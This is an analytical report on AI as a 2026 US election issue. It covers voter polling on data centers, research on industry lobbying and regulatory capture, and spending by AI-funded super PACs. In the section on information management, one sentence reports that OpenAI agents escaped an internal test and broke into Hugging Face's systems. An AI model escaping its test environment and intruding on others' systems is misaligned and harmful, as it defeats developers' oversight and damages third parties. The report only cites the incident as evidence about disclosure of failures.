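People oppose data centers for several reasons, and AI is seldom the main one. When TrueDot asked about worries, 23 percent named higher electricity bills, 15 percent AI harms, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water use. In August 2026, a group of academics asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. They report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* that 28 percent cited environmental damage, the most common reason, while 13 percent cited distrust of AI and its industry and 10 percent utility costs. The surveys differ on how many people cited bills, but in both only about one person in seven objected to AI itself.

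Voters express different fears when asked about AI in general. In the ABC survey, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it will eliminate many jobs, 54 percent that it will increase economic inequality and 33 percent that it will cause human extinction. During the campaign, Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, also called for greater protection of children online. After the election, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina promised to regulate AI chatbots.

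Each worry suggests a different kind of law. The table lists the rules politicians would be most likely to offer in response. These are inferences from the complaints, and pollsters did not ask about them.

| Worry | Likely rules | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Make data centers pay for their own power supply; end their tax breaks | Very small |
| Jobs | Retraining; notice or compensation for layoffs | Very small |
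| Children | Age limits and safety duties for chatbots | Small |
| Inequality | Higher taxes on AI companies and their owners | Small, unless the tax depends on risk |
| Hacking | Tests of a model's hacking ability before release; stronger security at developers | Large for AI-assisted attacks, smaller for other dangers |
| Extinction or loss of control | Tests for dangerous abilities; power to stop a model's training or release | Largest, if officials enforce the rules |

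Hacking looks like the most promising of these for a politician who wants to reduce catastrophic risk and needs votes. More than twice as many people see a high risk of hacking as of extinction, and those who see a high risk of hacking are a majority in every partisan group. A law that makes developers test models for hacking ability would create inspectors and reporting duties that a government could later extend to biological weapons or loss of control. But a legislature might pass this narrow law and consider the problem solved.

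Many voters fear losing control of AI, and that fear may be becoming partisan. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52 percent of the 1,004 voters polled from February 28 to March 2, 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans. Among Republicans, the share was 58 percent. In the October ABC survey, Republicans were the least worried about extinction, with 24 percent seeing a high risk, compared with 40 percent of Democrats. The two surveys used different questions, so opinion may not have changed. But President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and if his supporters are starting to agree with him, more public attention to catastrophic risk could reduce Republican support for restricting AI.

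### Did AI decide any races?

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and several of their best-known winners had campaigned against data centers. Sherrod Brown's ads called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and Brown took his Ohio seat. Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data centers in Texas and beat Governor Greg Abbott. Climate Power, an advocacy group that welcomed the backlash against data centers, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026).

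However, Democrats would probably have had a good year even if they had never mentioned data centers. In NBC's exit poll, 63 percent of voters disapproved of Trump's performance as president, 75 percent thought the economy was in poor shape, and 44 percent said opposing Trump was one reason for their House vote.

In an August survey of 1,000 adults by academic researchers, 48 percent of data center opponents intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to intend to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This does not establish whether opposing data centers made people favor Democrats or the reverse. Trump praised data centers loudly, so people who had turned against him for other reasons may have turned against data centers as well.

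How Republicans voted is a reason to doubt that opposition to data centers changes many votes. In CBS's exit poll, 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* notes that Republicans still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

Reason also cites an analysis of advertising data in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than other Democrats. That comparison is also flawed, because the ads clustered in states with competitive races, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Candidates in tight races usually have smaller margins than those in safe seats, whatever their ads are about. Reason suggests instead that the message gave Democrats little advantage because Republicans were using it too. NPR found that from January to August, more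 than $22 million in ads mentioning data centers supported Republicans and more than $21 million supported Democrats, mostly with the same complaints about tax breaks and electricity bills.

An experiment like the one Gilens and colleagues ran on governors could avoid these problems by randomly varying a candidate's position on AI while keeping the party label fixed. Without that control, the Ohio result shows mainly what it would have taken for data centers to decide the race. Brown won by about five points, so Husted would have tied him if about 2.5 percent of voters had switched from Brown to Husted. That is close to the 3 percent who called data centers their top issue nationally. But nearly all of that 3 percent would have to have preferred Husted on everything else, and many were surely Democrats already.

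### How candidates responded

Politicians changed their positions without waiting for proof that the issue changed votes. Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) examined 20,751 political ads that mentioned data centers. In January, 42 percent of the ads supported data centers and 31 percent criticized them. By October, 3 percent supported them and 57 percent criticized them. By early October, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won re-election, had put more than half of his 2026 advertising money into ads that mentioned data centers, according to Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms*.

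Abbott's reversal in Texas was the most abrupt. In 2025, he said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes his announcement in 2026 that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Hinojosa told voters that the pause existed "in name only". Abbott's case shows that an officeholder can react to public anger within months, but that the first reaction may be an announcement backed by little action.

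In Florida, the Republican Byron Donalds won the governorship after endorsing state AI regulation, although a super PAC whose funders opposed such regulation had supported him. His political committee also accounted for 11 percent of national spending on ads about data centers as of October 2. Donalds evidently did not think a Republican had to follow Trump on AI in a state the party could win.

Other candidates had already written state AI laws. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most sweeping, both won seats in the House of Representatives, and Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost a Democratic primary in June after AI groups spent heavily for and against him. Three races are too few to show whether such a record wins votes, but Rutinel's and Wiener's victories show that candidates who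 have one can still be elected.

Catastrophic risk from AI was a smaller theme. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia raised it in his victory speech, saying that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own technology could cause human extinction. The line appeals to resentment of the rich as well as to fear of AI, so a senator could act on it as easily by taxing billionaires as by requiring tests of AI models.

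## How does the AI industry influence the people who write the rules?

Few Americans base their vote on AI, so the officials who write AI rules hear mainly from people with a stake in the details. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a large stake usually organizes better than the public. A policy benefits people whether or not they helped to win it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker in a small group, because each member has more to lose and can see who isn't contributing.

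Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $2 billion and would be worth $60 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $15 billion and the developers would lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having. If one developer spends $20 million on a campaign that raises the chance of defeating the rule by 5 percentage points, it saves $100 million on average. A citizen who gives $20 to an equally effective campaign of the same size for the rule gains about three ten-thousandths of a cent on average, because the gift pays for only a millionth of the campaign.

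The public doesn't always lose such contests. Data centers angered people enough that they gathered signatures and voted. A few wealthy donors can also fund the public's side without waiting for millions of people to organize.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often want regulation, because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

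### Rules that are too weak or too heavy

Regulatory capture can produce rules that shut out small competitors or rules that barely protect the public. Suppose a law makes every developer run $50 million of tests before it releases a model. A developer with $20 billion of revenue would spend 0.25 percent of it on the tests, while a start-up with $40 million of revenue could not afford to release a model. The large developer might support the law even if the tests did little for safety. If large developers instead persuaded lawmakers to require only a published statement of each company's safety practices, start-ups could still compete, but the public would get very little protection.

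A single law can fail in both ways. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then not have to change anything, while their smaller competitors would have to catch up.

Regulating only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power can spare start-ups, but companies can also lobby to raise that threshold until few models exceed it. European interviewees said companies had tried this with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. They said companies had also sought a broad exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

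### Lobbying, donations and jobs

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI at the time. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10, information management in 9, and the influence of status and of the media in 7 each. These counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, but are little evidence of how much each one changes policy. Most of the experts worked at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Only two had been congressional staffers, so the interviews mostly record the views of people who observe lobbying rather than people who have been lobbied.

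Advocacy is direct contact with officials, including private meetings, panels and dinners. One interviewee said elected officials feel they have to see lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. In 2023, industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI, and 77 percent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered were with industry.

Spending has since grown. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the first three months of 2026, 11 technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying, according to the political reform group Issue One, cited in Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that six of them together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. The company totals include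 lobbying on issues other than AI, such as taxes and trade.

Meta still spends the most on lobbying, at $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). That was barely more than the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Companies that specialize in AI are increasing their spending much faster. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before.

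POGO puts the three companies' lobbying total for the quarter at about $7.5 million. Their own filings add up to $5.8 million, with $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. That would make the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher.

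AI companies spend very little on influencing policy compared with what they have at stake. Nvidia is worth about $6 trillion and reported spending $6.04 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. It would recover that money if lobbying raised the company's value by about one part in a million.

A lobbying total doesn't show what the money achieved. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that when a company lists a bill in its filing, readers can't tell whether it supports or opposes the bill. Some companies favor more oversight. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, for instance, covered export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated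 when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Public statements can mislead too. Many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, according to press reports that Wei and colleagues cite. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore endorse a rule while a trade association it helps fund lobbies against the rule.

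Four interviewees considered donations an important channel of influence by early 2024. One of them pointed to a 2023 announcement by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. The firm said it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. The interviewee said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such an announcement can influence officials before the firm has spent any money.

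The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the companies it regulates. In 2023, for example, a former top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was a policy executive at Microsoft. When Schumer held his first forum on AI that year, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives there, though the former aide may have had nothing to do with that. In France, Cédric O was minister for digital affairs and a known critic of the technology industry before he helped found the AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements.

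The prospect of an industry job can influence officials long before they leave government. Suppose an official earns $170,000 and could earn $700,000 at a developer. If strict enforcement would cut the chance of getting that job from 20 percent to 5 percent, it would reduce the official's expected pay by about $80,000 a year. But an official can become more employable by writing a complicated rule, because companies will need people who understand it. One interviewee expected companies to compete for whoever wrote the first AI rules, partly because that person would have so many connections.

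Governments also need people who know the technology. One interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s because so few credible experts are independent of the industry. Two others did not see the revolving door as a major problem for AI at the time. Most directly, companies can pay for staff inside government, as Google, Microsoft and others did in 2023 by funding congressional staffers who worked on AI. The former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. That could reflect industry influence or just a better understanding of the technology.

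### What officials know and believe

Information capture is when companies gain influence by controlling what policymakers know. Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting, a channel through which companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider. For example, companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States can win an "arms race" with China only if it avoids regulating general-purpose AI.

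Companies also propose solutions before governments do. In 2023, Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and several leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House. One interviewee worried that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. A legislator in a hurry may copy a company's framework because it is already written, and so adopt the company's threshold for treating a model as dangerous. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always bad, because companies have tried these practices and know which ones work.

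The former congressional staffer also said that companies steer debates toward technical details, because they know more about them than officials do and can produce more data. For example, a legislative committee might spend months on how many tasks a safety test should include and never decide who can block a release if a model fails.

Information management means withholding facts or releasing only the flattering ones. OpenAI disclosed less about its GPT-4 model when it released it in 2023 than developers normally did at the time. Interviewees also said that companies publicize examples of responsible AI use to suggest that regulation is unnecessary.

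This channel matters a great deal for catastrophic risk because much of the evidence comes from tests that developers run on their own unreleased models. Outsiders still learn of some failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Infobae. Hugging Face could report the intrusion, but outsiders may not see a failure that stays inside a developer's own computers.

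Industry's influence can also be social. One interviewee said that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another said that executives present "builders" as the only people who really understand AI. Leaders of large technology companies have become a "fixture" at the White House, according to Fortune, and attend its dinners and film screenings.

AI companies can influence academic research because it needs money and computing power, and they have a lot of both. They can do this without changing any researcher's mind, by funding those who already agree with them. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers think strict AI rules are unnecessary, 70 disagree, and each writes one paper a year. If companies give the 30 enough money to write two papers each, policymakers will see 60 papers against strict rules instead of 30, and still 70 in favor.

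Even critics of the AI industry often have ties to it. At a conference on AI ethics, one interviewee asked a small group of researchers critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a large percentage had.

Journalists often quote technology companies when they cover AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of AI coverage in the *New York Times* in which 67 percent of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. But coverage that quotes companies often can still be unfriendly to them, and two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said news outlets can be "super anti-tech".

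### Attempts to count industry influence

These examples show that the channels exist, but not how common they are. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to hype about new technology, then looked for them in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common argument against regulation, which appeared in 16 of the articles, was that it stifles innovation. Charities such as the MacArthur Foundation fund the lab that led this work, so donors are paying for scrutiny that the public is unlikely to organize itself.

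Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their counts could not measure it, because the counts depend heavily on which articles were chosen. The researchers took 25 articles from their own collection on capture and 75 from Reuters' coverage of AI policy around three international summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from their collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles.

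Judging what counted as an instance was also difficult. Two researchers read each article independently and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35, their choices had nothing in common. They settled these differences by discussion.

Their idea of capture is also broader than that of Wei and colleagues, whose definition requires a policy outcome that harms the public interest. Birhane and colleagues count a company's breach of existing copyright or privacy law as capture, for instance, even if the company has not influenced any policy. They argue that policymakers should treat capture as an "emergency", but their study is better suited to showing investigators what to look for.

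Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied one channel of influence that leaves a public record, written comments to US agencies. Before an agency issues a regulation, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. The researchers collected responses to 40 requests for comment about AI from 10 agencies. Removing short comments, duplicates and mass mailings left 2,664. They used AI models to help find and classify the sources each comment cited.

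The table shows their estimates for comments of the same, typical length. Each group's number of citations is their estimate for businesses multiplied by that group's relative rate.

| Who commented | Citations per comment | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times as many |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference |
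| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times as many |
| Civil society organizations | 9.3 | 3.4 times as many |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |

The results count against one version of information capture. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes how well-resourced participants can gain an advantage by giving an agency large volumes of technical information. If AI companies did this through public comments, their comments should contain more evidence than other comments, but they contain less. This fits the earlier interviews, where only one expert mentioned information overload.

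The evidence is much weaker against other versions, and Tran and colleagues claim only that public comments "alone" do not look like a means of information capture. A company that wanted to withhold information from a regulator would also cite little, so the low numbers are compatible with information management. They also separate businesses from the trade associations that often represent them. Trade associations cited 3.3 times as many legal sources as businesses, so companies may leave the legal argument to them.

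Citing one's own work was no more typical of businesses than of other commenters. Thirty-eight organizations made 55 percent of all self-citations, and only 10 of them were businesses, while 13 were civil society organizations. Regulators worried about one-sided evidence therefore have reason to check who produced it, whatever kind of organization submits it.

Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence influenced the agencies, because many of the requests have not led to a regulation. Earlier studies that they review suggest that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final regulations. If the same is true for AI, businesses must get that influence from something other than citations, such as private meetings or the threat of a lawsuit. Comments may also matter less than they appear to. Love (2026), which they also review, examined 854 federal rules and found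 that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

According to Wei and colleagues, most people who talk about capture in AI policy mean Stigler's version, in which established companies support strict rules to keep competitors out. The accusation became common after May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Critics saw the proposal as an attempt to protect OpenAI's lead, because start-ups and groups that release open-source models might struggle to get a license.

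The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed took this danger less seriously than the danger of weak rules. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to limit competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said AI companies were not yet trying to protect their markets through regulation because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic now sell AI on a large scale.

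The other doubter said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a company needs a billion dollars to train a competing model. This is still a good argument about frontier developers, but it is weaker for companies that build cheaper models or adapt existing ones, because a licensing system could stop them even though training costs don't.

OpenAI's later actions don't fit a plan to gain an advantage through heavy regulation. In March 2025, it proposed that companies get relief from regulation in return for working with the government, according to Exame. In the third quarter of 2026, it lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors, Infobae reports.

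Stigler might have been more interested in the antitrust request than in the licensing proposal. Antitrust law bars agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and companies may fear that it also covers cooperation on safety. With legal protection, developers could warn one another about dangerous behavior in their models, and perhaps agree to test for longer before release. But the same conversations could help them raise prices or delay cheaper products, especially if the protection were broad and nobody from the government attended.

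Companies also have a reason to accuse others of capture, because the accusation can discredit a rule that would cost them money. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these complaints, citing Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among others. Both had an interest in lighter regulation, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and Meta released its models for others to download.

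A different criticism is that talk of safety can weaken regulation. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies. For example, a government might accept a developer's safety framework in place of a law.

Who pays for a rule and how much danger it removes are better guides to its merit than its supporters' motives, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public. For instance, a testing requirement that applied only to models costing more than $500 million to train would place no direct burden on a start-up that spends $5 million. A company that supports such a rule is mostly asking for regulation of itself and its largest competitors. If it wants the same tests for every model, however small, there is more reason to suspect that it wants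 to keep competitors out.

### Has the industry captured AI policy?

Most of the experts interviewed in early 2024 did not think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. There was also little regulation to capture, because no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate over regulation continues.

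Lobbying has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026, according to POGO. Policy has also moved in the direction most interviewees feared. Birhane and colleagues say the European Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the law had fully taken effect. They also say that a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies helped draft, became weaker at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, agreed with the White House to regulate themselves.

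In work that Tran and colleagues cite, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that policies that suit an industry are not proof of regulatory capture. A government may want light regulation for its own reasons.

Better evidence would trace a specific change in a rule to a company's request. Birhane and colleagues report that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, claims to have such evidence. The group says its documents show that years of pressure from technology companies reduced safety obligations and won exceptions for some of their main AI products. The group opposes the companies, but other researchers can check documents more easily than an expert's general impression.

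The industry's influence in Washington has limits. Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission has sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, demanding information about safety incidents and privacy policies. If the companies fully controlled the agency, it probably would not have sent them, though a demand for information commits the agency to little.

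## How much does the industry's money buy?

Lobbying targets officials already in office, but in 2026 people who had made fortunes from AI also spent heavily to influence who was elected. Election spending can help an industry by electing candidates who agree with it, by deterring legislators from proposing rules it dislikes, or by giving its representatives access to lawmakers. Each effect needs separate evidence, because one can occur without the others. For example, spending can deter other legislators even when the donor's candidate loses, and a donor can get a meeting with a senator and still lose the vote.

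### Two networks funded by AI money

Most of the money went through super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related spending.

The Leading the Future network started in August 2025 to promote light federal rules that would override stricter state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

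Public First, which supports stricter regulation, started a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit behind the network, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", WYSU (2026) reports. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. But a restricted gift can still free the nonprofit's other money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of its employees also gave about $3.2 million to the network's super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

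Both sides therefore relied on AI money, and critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business. The two networks' combined spending is a poor measure of the industry's power over Congress, because some of each side's money only offset the other's.

### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, with two races still undecided, according to NDTV Profit. One of those races was in Mississippi, where the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith has since lost, as PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026) reported on November 11. Leading the Future's final count is therefore 41 or 42 of 48, or roughly 85 to 88 percent. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own account, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, or 59 percent.

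These rates mostly reflect which races each network chose. Suppose one network backs 40 favorites in safe seats, who each have a 98 percent chance of winning, and 8 candidates in even races. Another backs 5 such favorites and 12 candidates in even races. If the money has no effect, about 43 of the first network's 48 candidates will win, and about 11 of the second's 17. The real results are close to these hypothetical ones, so they are compatible with neither network having changed any outcome.

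The record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network on which Leading the Future modeled itself, shows how large this effect can be. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The AI networks mostly avoided close general elections too. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested ones by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on general elections, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Spending on a sure winner cannot change the result, but it may earn the winner's goodwill.

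Primaries, in which each party's voters choose its candidate, are a better place to look for an effect on who gets elected. In a safe seat, whoever wins the favored party's primary will almost certainly go to Congress. The parties' large super PACs rarely spend much on primaries, as Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) points out, so an outside group meets less competition. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

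Research on campaigning also suggests that money matters more in primaries than in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. They found effects in primaries, where voters cannot use party to choose between candidates.

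The networks' primary ads often had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, that called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 to air it, and Gober won the nomination. A candidate who wins this way has no mandate from voters on AI but knows who paid for the ad.

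### What the spending totals count

Published totals for the same network differ by tens of millions of dollars. The table shows what each of the main figures includes. An independent expenditure is money a group spends directly to support or oppose a candidate, for example on a television ad.

| Network | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Money committed, as the network announced | NDTV Profit |
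| Leading the Future | $80.8 million | Money its super PACs reported raising | Citation Needed |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | Independent expenditures in 50 federal races, as of November 22 | Citation Needed |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Spending on the midterms, by its own account | NDTV Profit |
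| Public First | $23.3 million | Independent expenditures in 14 federal races, as of October 22 | Citation Needed |

The lower figures are consistent with each other. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million in primaries and roughly $10 million in general elections, or about $37.3 million in all. Sledge puts both networks' primary spending at $50.7 million, which leaves $23.3 million for Public First. That matches the tracker's total for Public First as of October 22, so its super PACs had apparently spent almost nothing directly on general elections by then.

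The higher figures probably include spending that the federal tally leaves out. Leading the Future, for instance, paid for ads in the Florida governor's race, and Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. Some of Public First's total may also have come in the last two weeks of the campaign. Stan cites an even larger figure from the same tracker, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, but it covers AI super PACs in general.

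The amounts that groups announce are an unreliable guide to their strength, because a group that wants to frighten legislators has a reason to make its budget look large. Leading the Future claimed to have raised more than $125 million in 2025, but its filings for that year showed a little over $50 million, according to Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026).

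### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's largest campaign was against Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Bores was running for the Manhattan House seat of Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district is heavily Democratic, so the crowded June primary would in effect decide Nadler's successor.

Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, of which the tracker recorded $13.2 million as independent expenditures. Bores therefore had nearly twice as much AI money on his side as against him. He still finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan.

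Observers disagree about why he lost. Miller and colleagues describe Bores as "buried by Big Tech's coffers". But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes one observer, Calvin, who took the lack of celebration from Leading the Future as a sign that "they know they were not responsible for it". A single race cannot settle the matter, because nobody knows how Bores would have done with no AI money on either side. He might have lost to Lasher anyway, or never have come so close without Public First.

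Even if the ads defeated Bores, they did not keep a supporter of AI safety out of the seat. Leading the Future may instead have wanted to show other legislators what could happen to them. Spread over the 535 members of Congress, $8.2 million comes to about $15,000 each. If one defeat makes many of them cautious, it is a much cheaper way to influence Congress than fighting each of them separately.

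Suppose a House member thinks that sponsoring an AI safety bill has a 1-in-10 chance of provoking a similar campaign against her, and that such a campaign would cut her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then lower her chance of re-election by 2 points. She might accept that for a bill she cares about deeply, but not for one of several dozen she mildly favors. A super PAC that promises to defend sponsors reduces the risk, and Public First showed that it would spend more than the attackers.

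The backlash against the $8.2 million campaign also made the threat less credible. At the end of June, Public First's parent nonprofit said it had raised $20 million in the previous ten days, and more than $80 million in all (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Its organizers attributed the surge to anger at spending against candidates who favored regulation. Brockman canceled a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again.

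Deterrence is hard to measure because its main result would be bills that nobody introduces. The best-known precedent is the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024. White thinks much of the industry's influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. In 2026, the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. His victory gives legislators a reason to reconsider if they had concluded from his defeat that opposing the industry was dangerous.

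At least one politician concluded that AI money was worth attacking. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won a seat in the state Senate, Axios reports. AI money failed to deter some people in 2026, but Fiefia may be unusually bold, and nobody has counted the legislators who quietly left AI alone because of the money.

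### A loss in South Carolina and a disappointing win in Florida

Leading the Future spent more supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, than it did on any other competitive general election. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million on her in the final weeks, according to Stan, although NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million and a later copy of the tracker gives $5.2 million. One of the committees was Building the Future, a new super PAC that supports candidates who favor data centers. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

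Graham could have lost without any spending by AI groups, so his defeat doesn't show that their money backfired. Hyde-Smith lost in Mississippi, which Trump had carried by 20 points, to a Democrat who campaigned on living costs and healthcare, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). A national swing large enough to defeat her could have defeated Graham too. His defeat does show that $5 million was not enough to save a candidate from that swing. A much larger sum also failed in Texas, where Elon Musk spent $205 million on a losing Senate candidate, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

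Donors may also fail to get the policy they want when their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, before he endorsed state AI regulation. Bribery laws would forbid a contract binding a candidate to a super PAC's position. If the candidate changes position after the ads have run, donors can only refuse to help next time or support an opponent.

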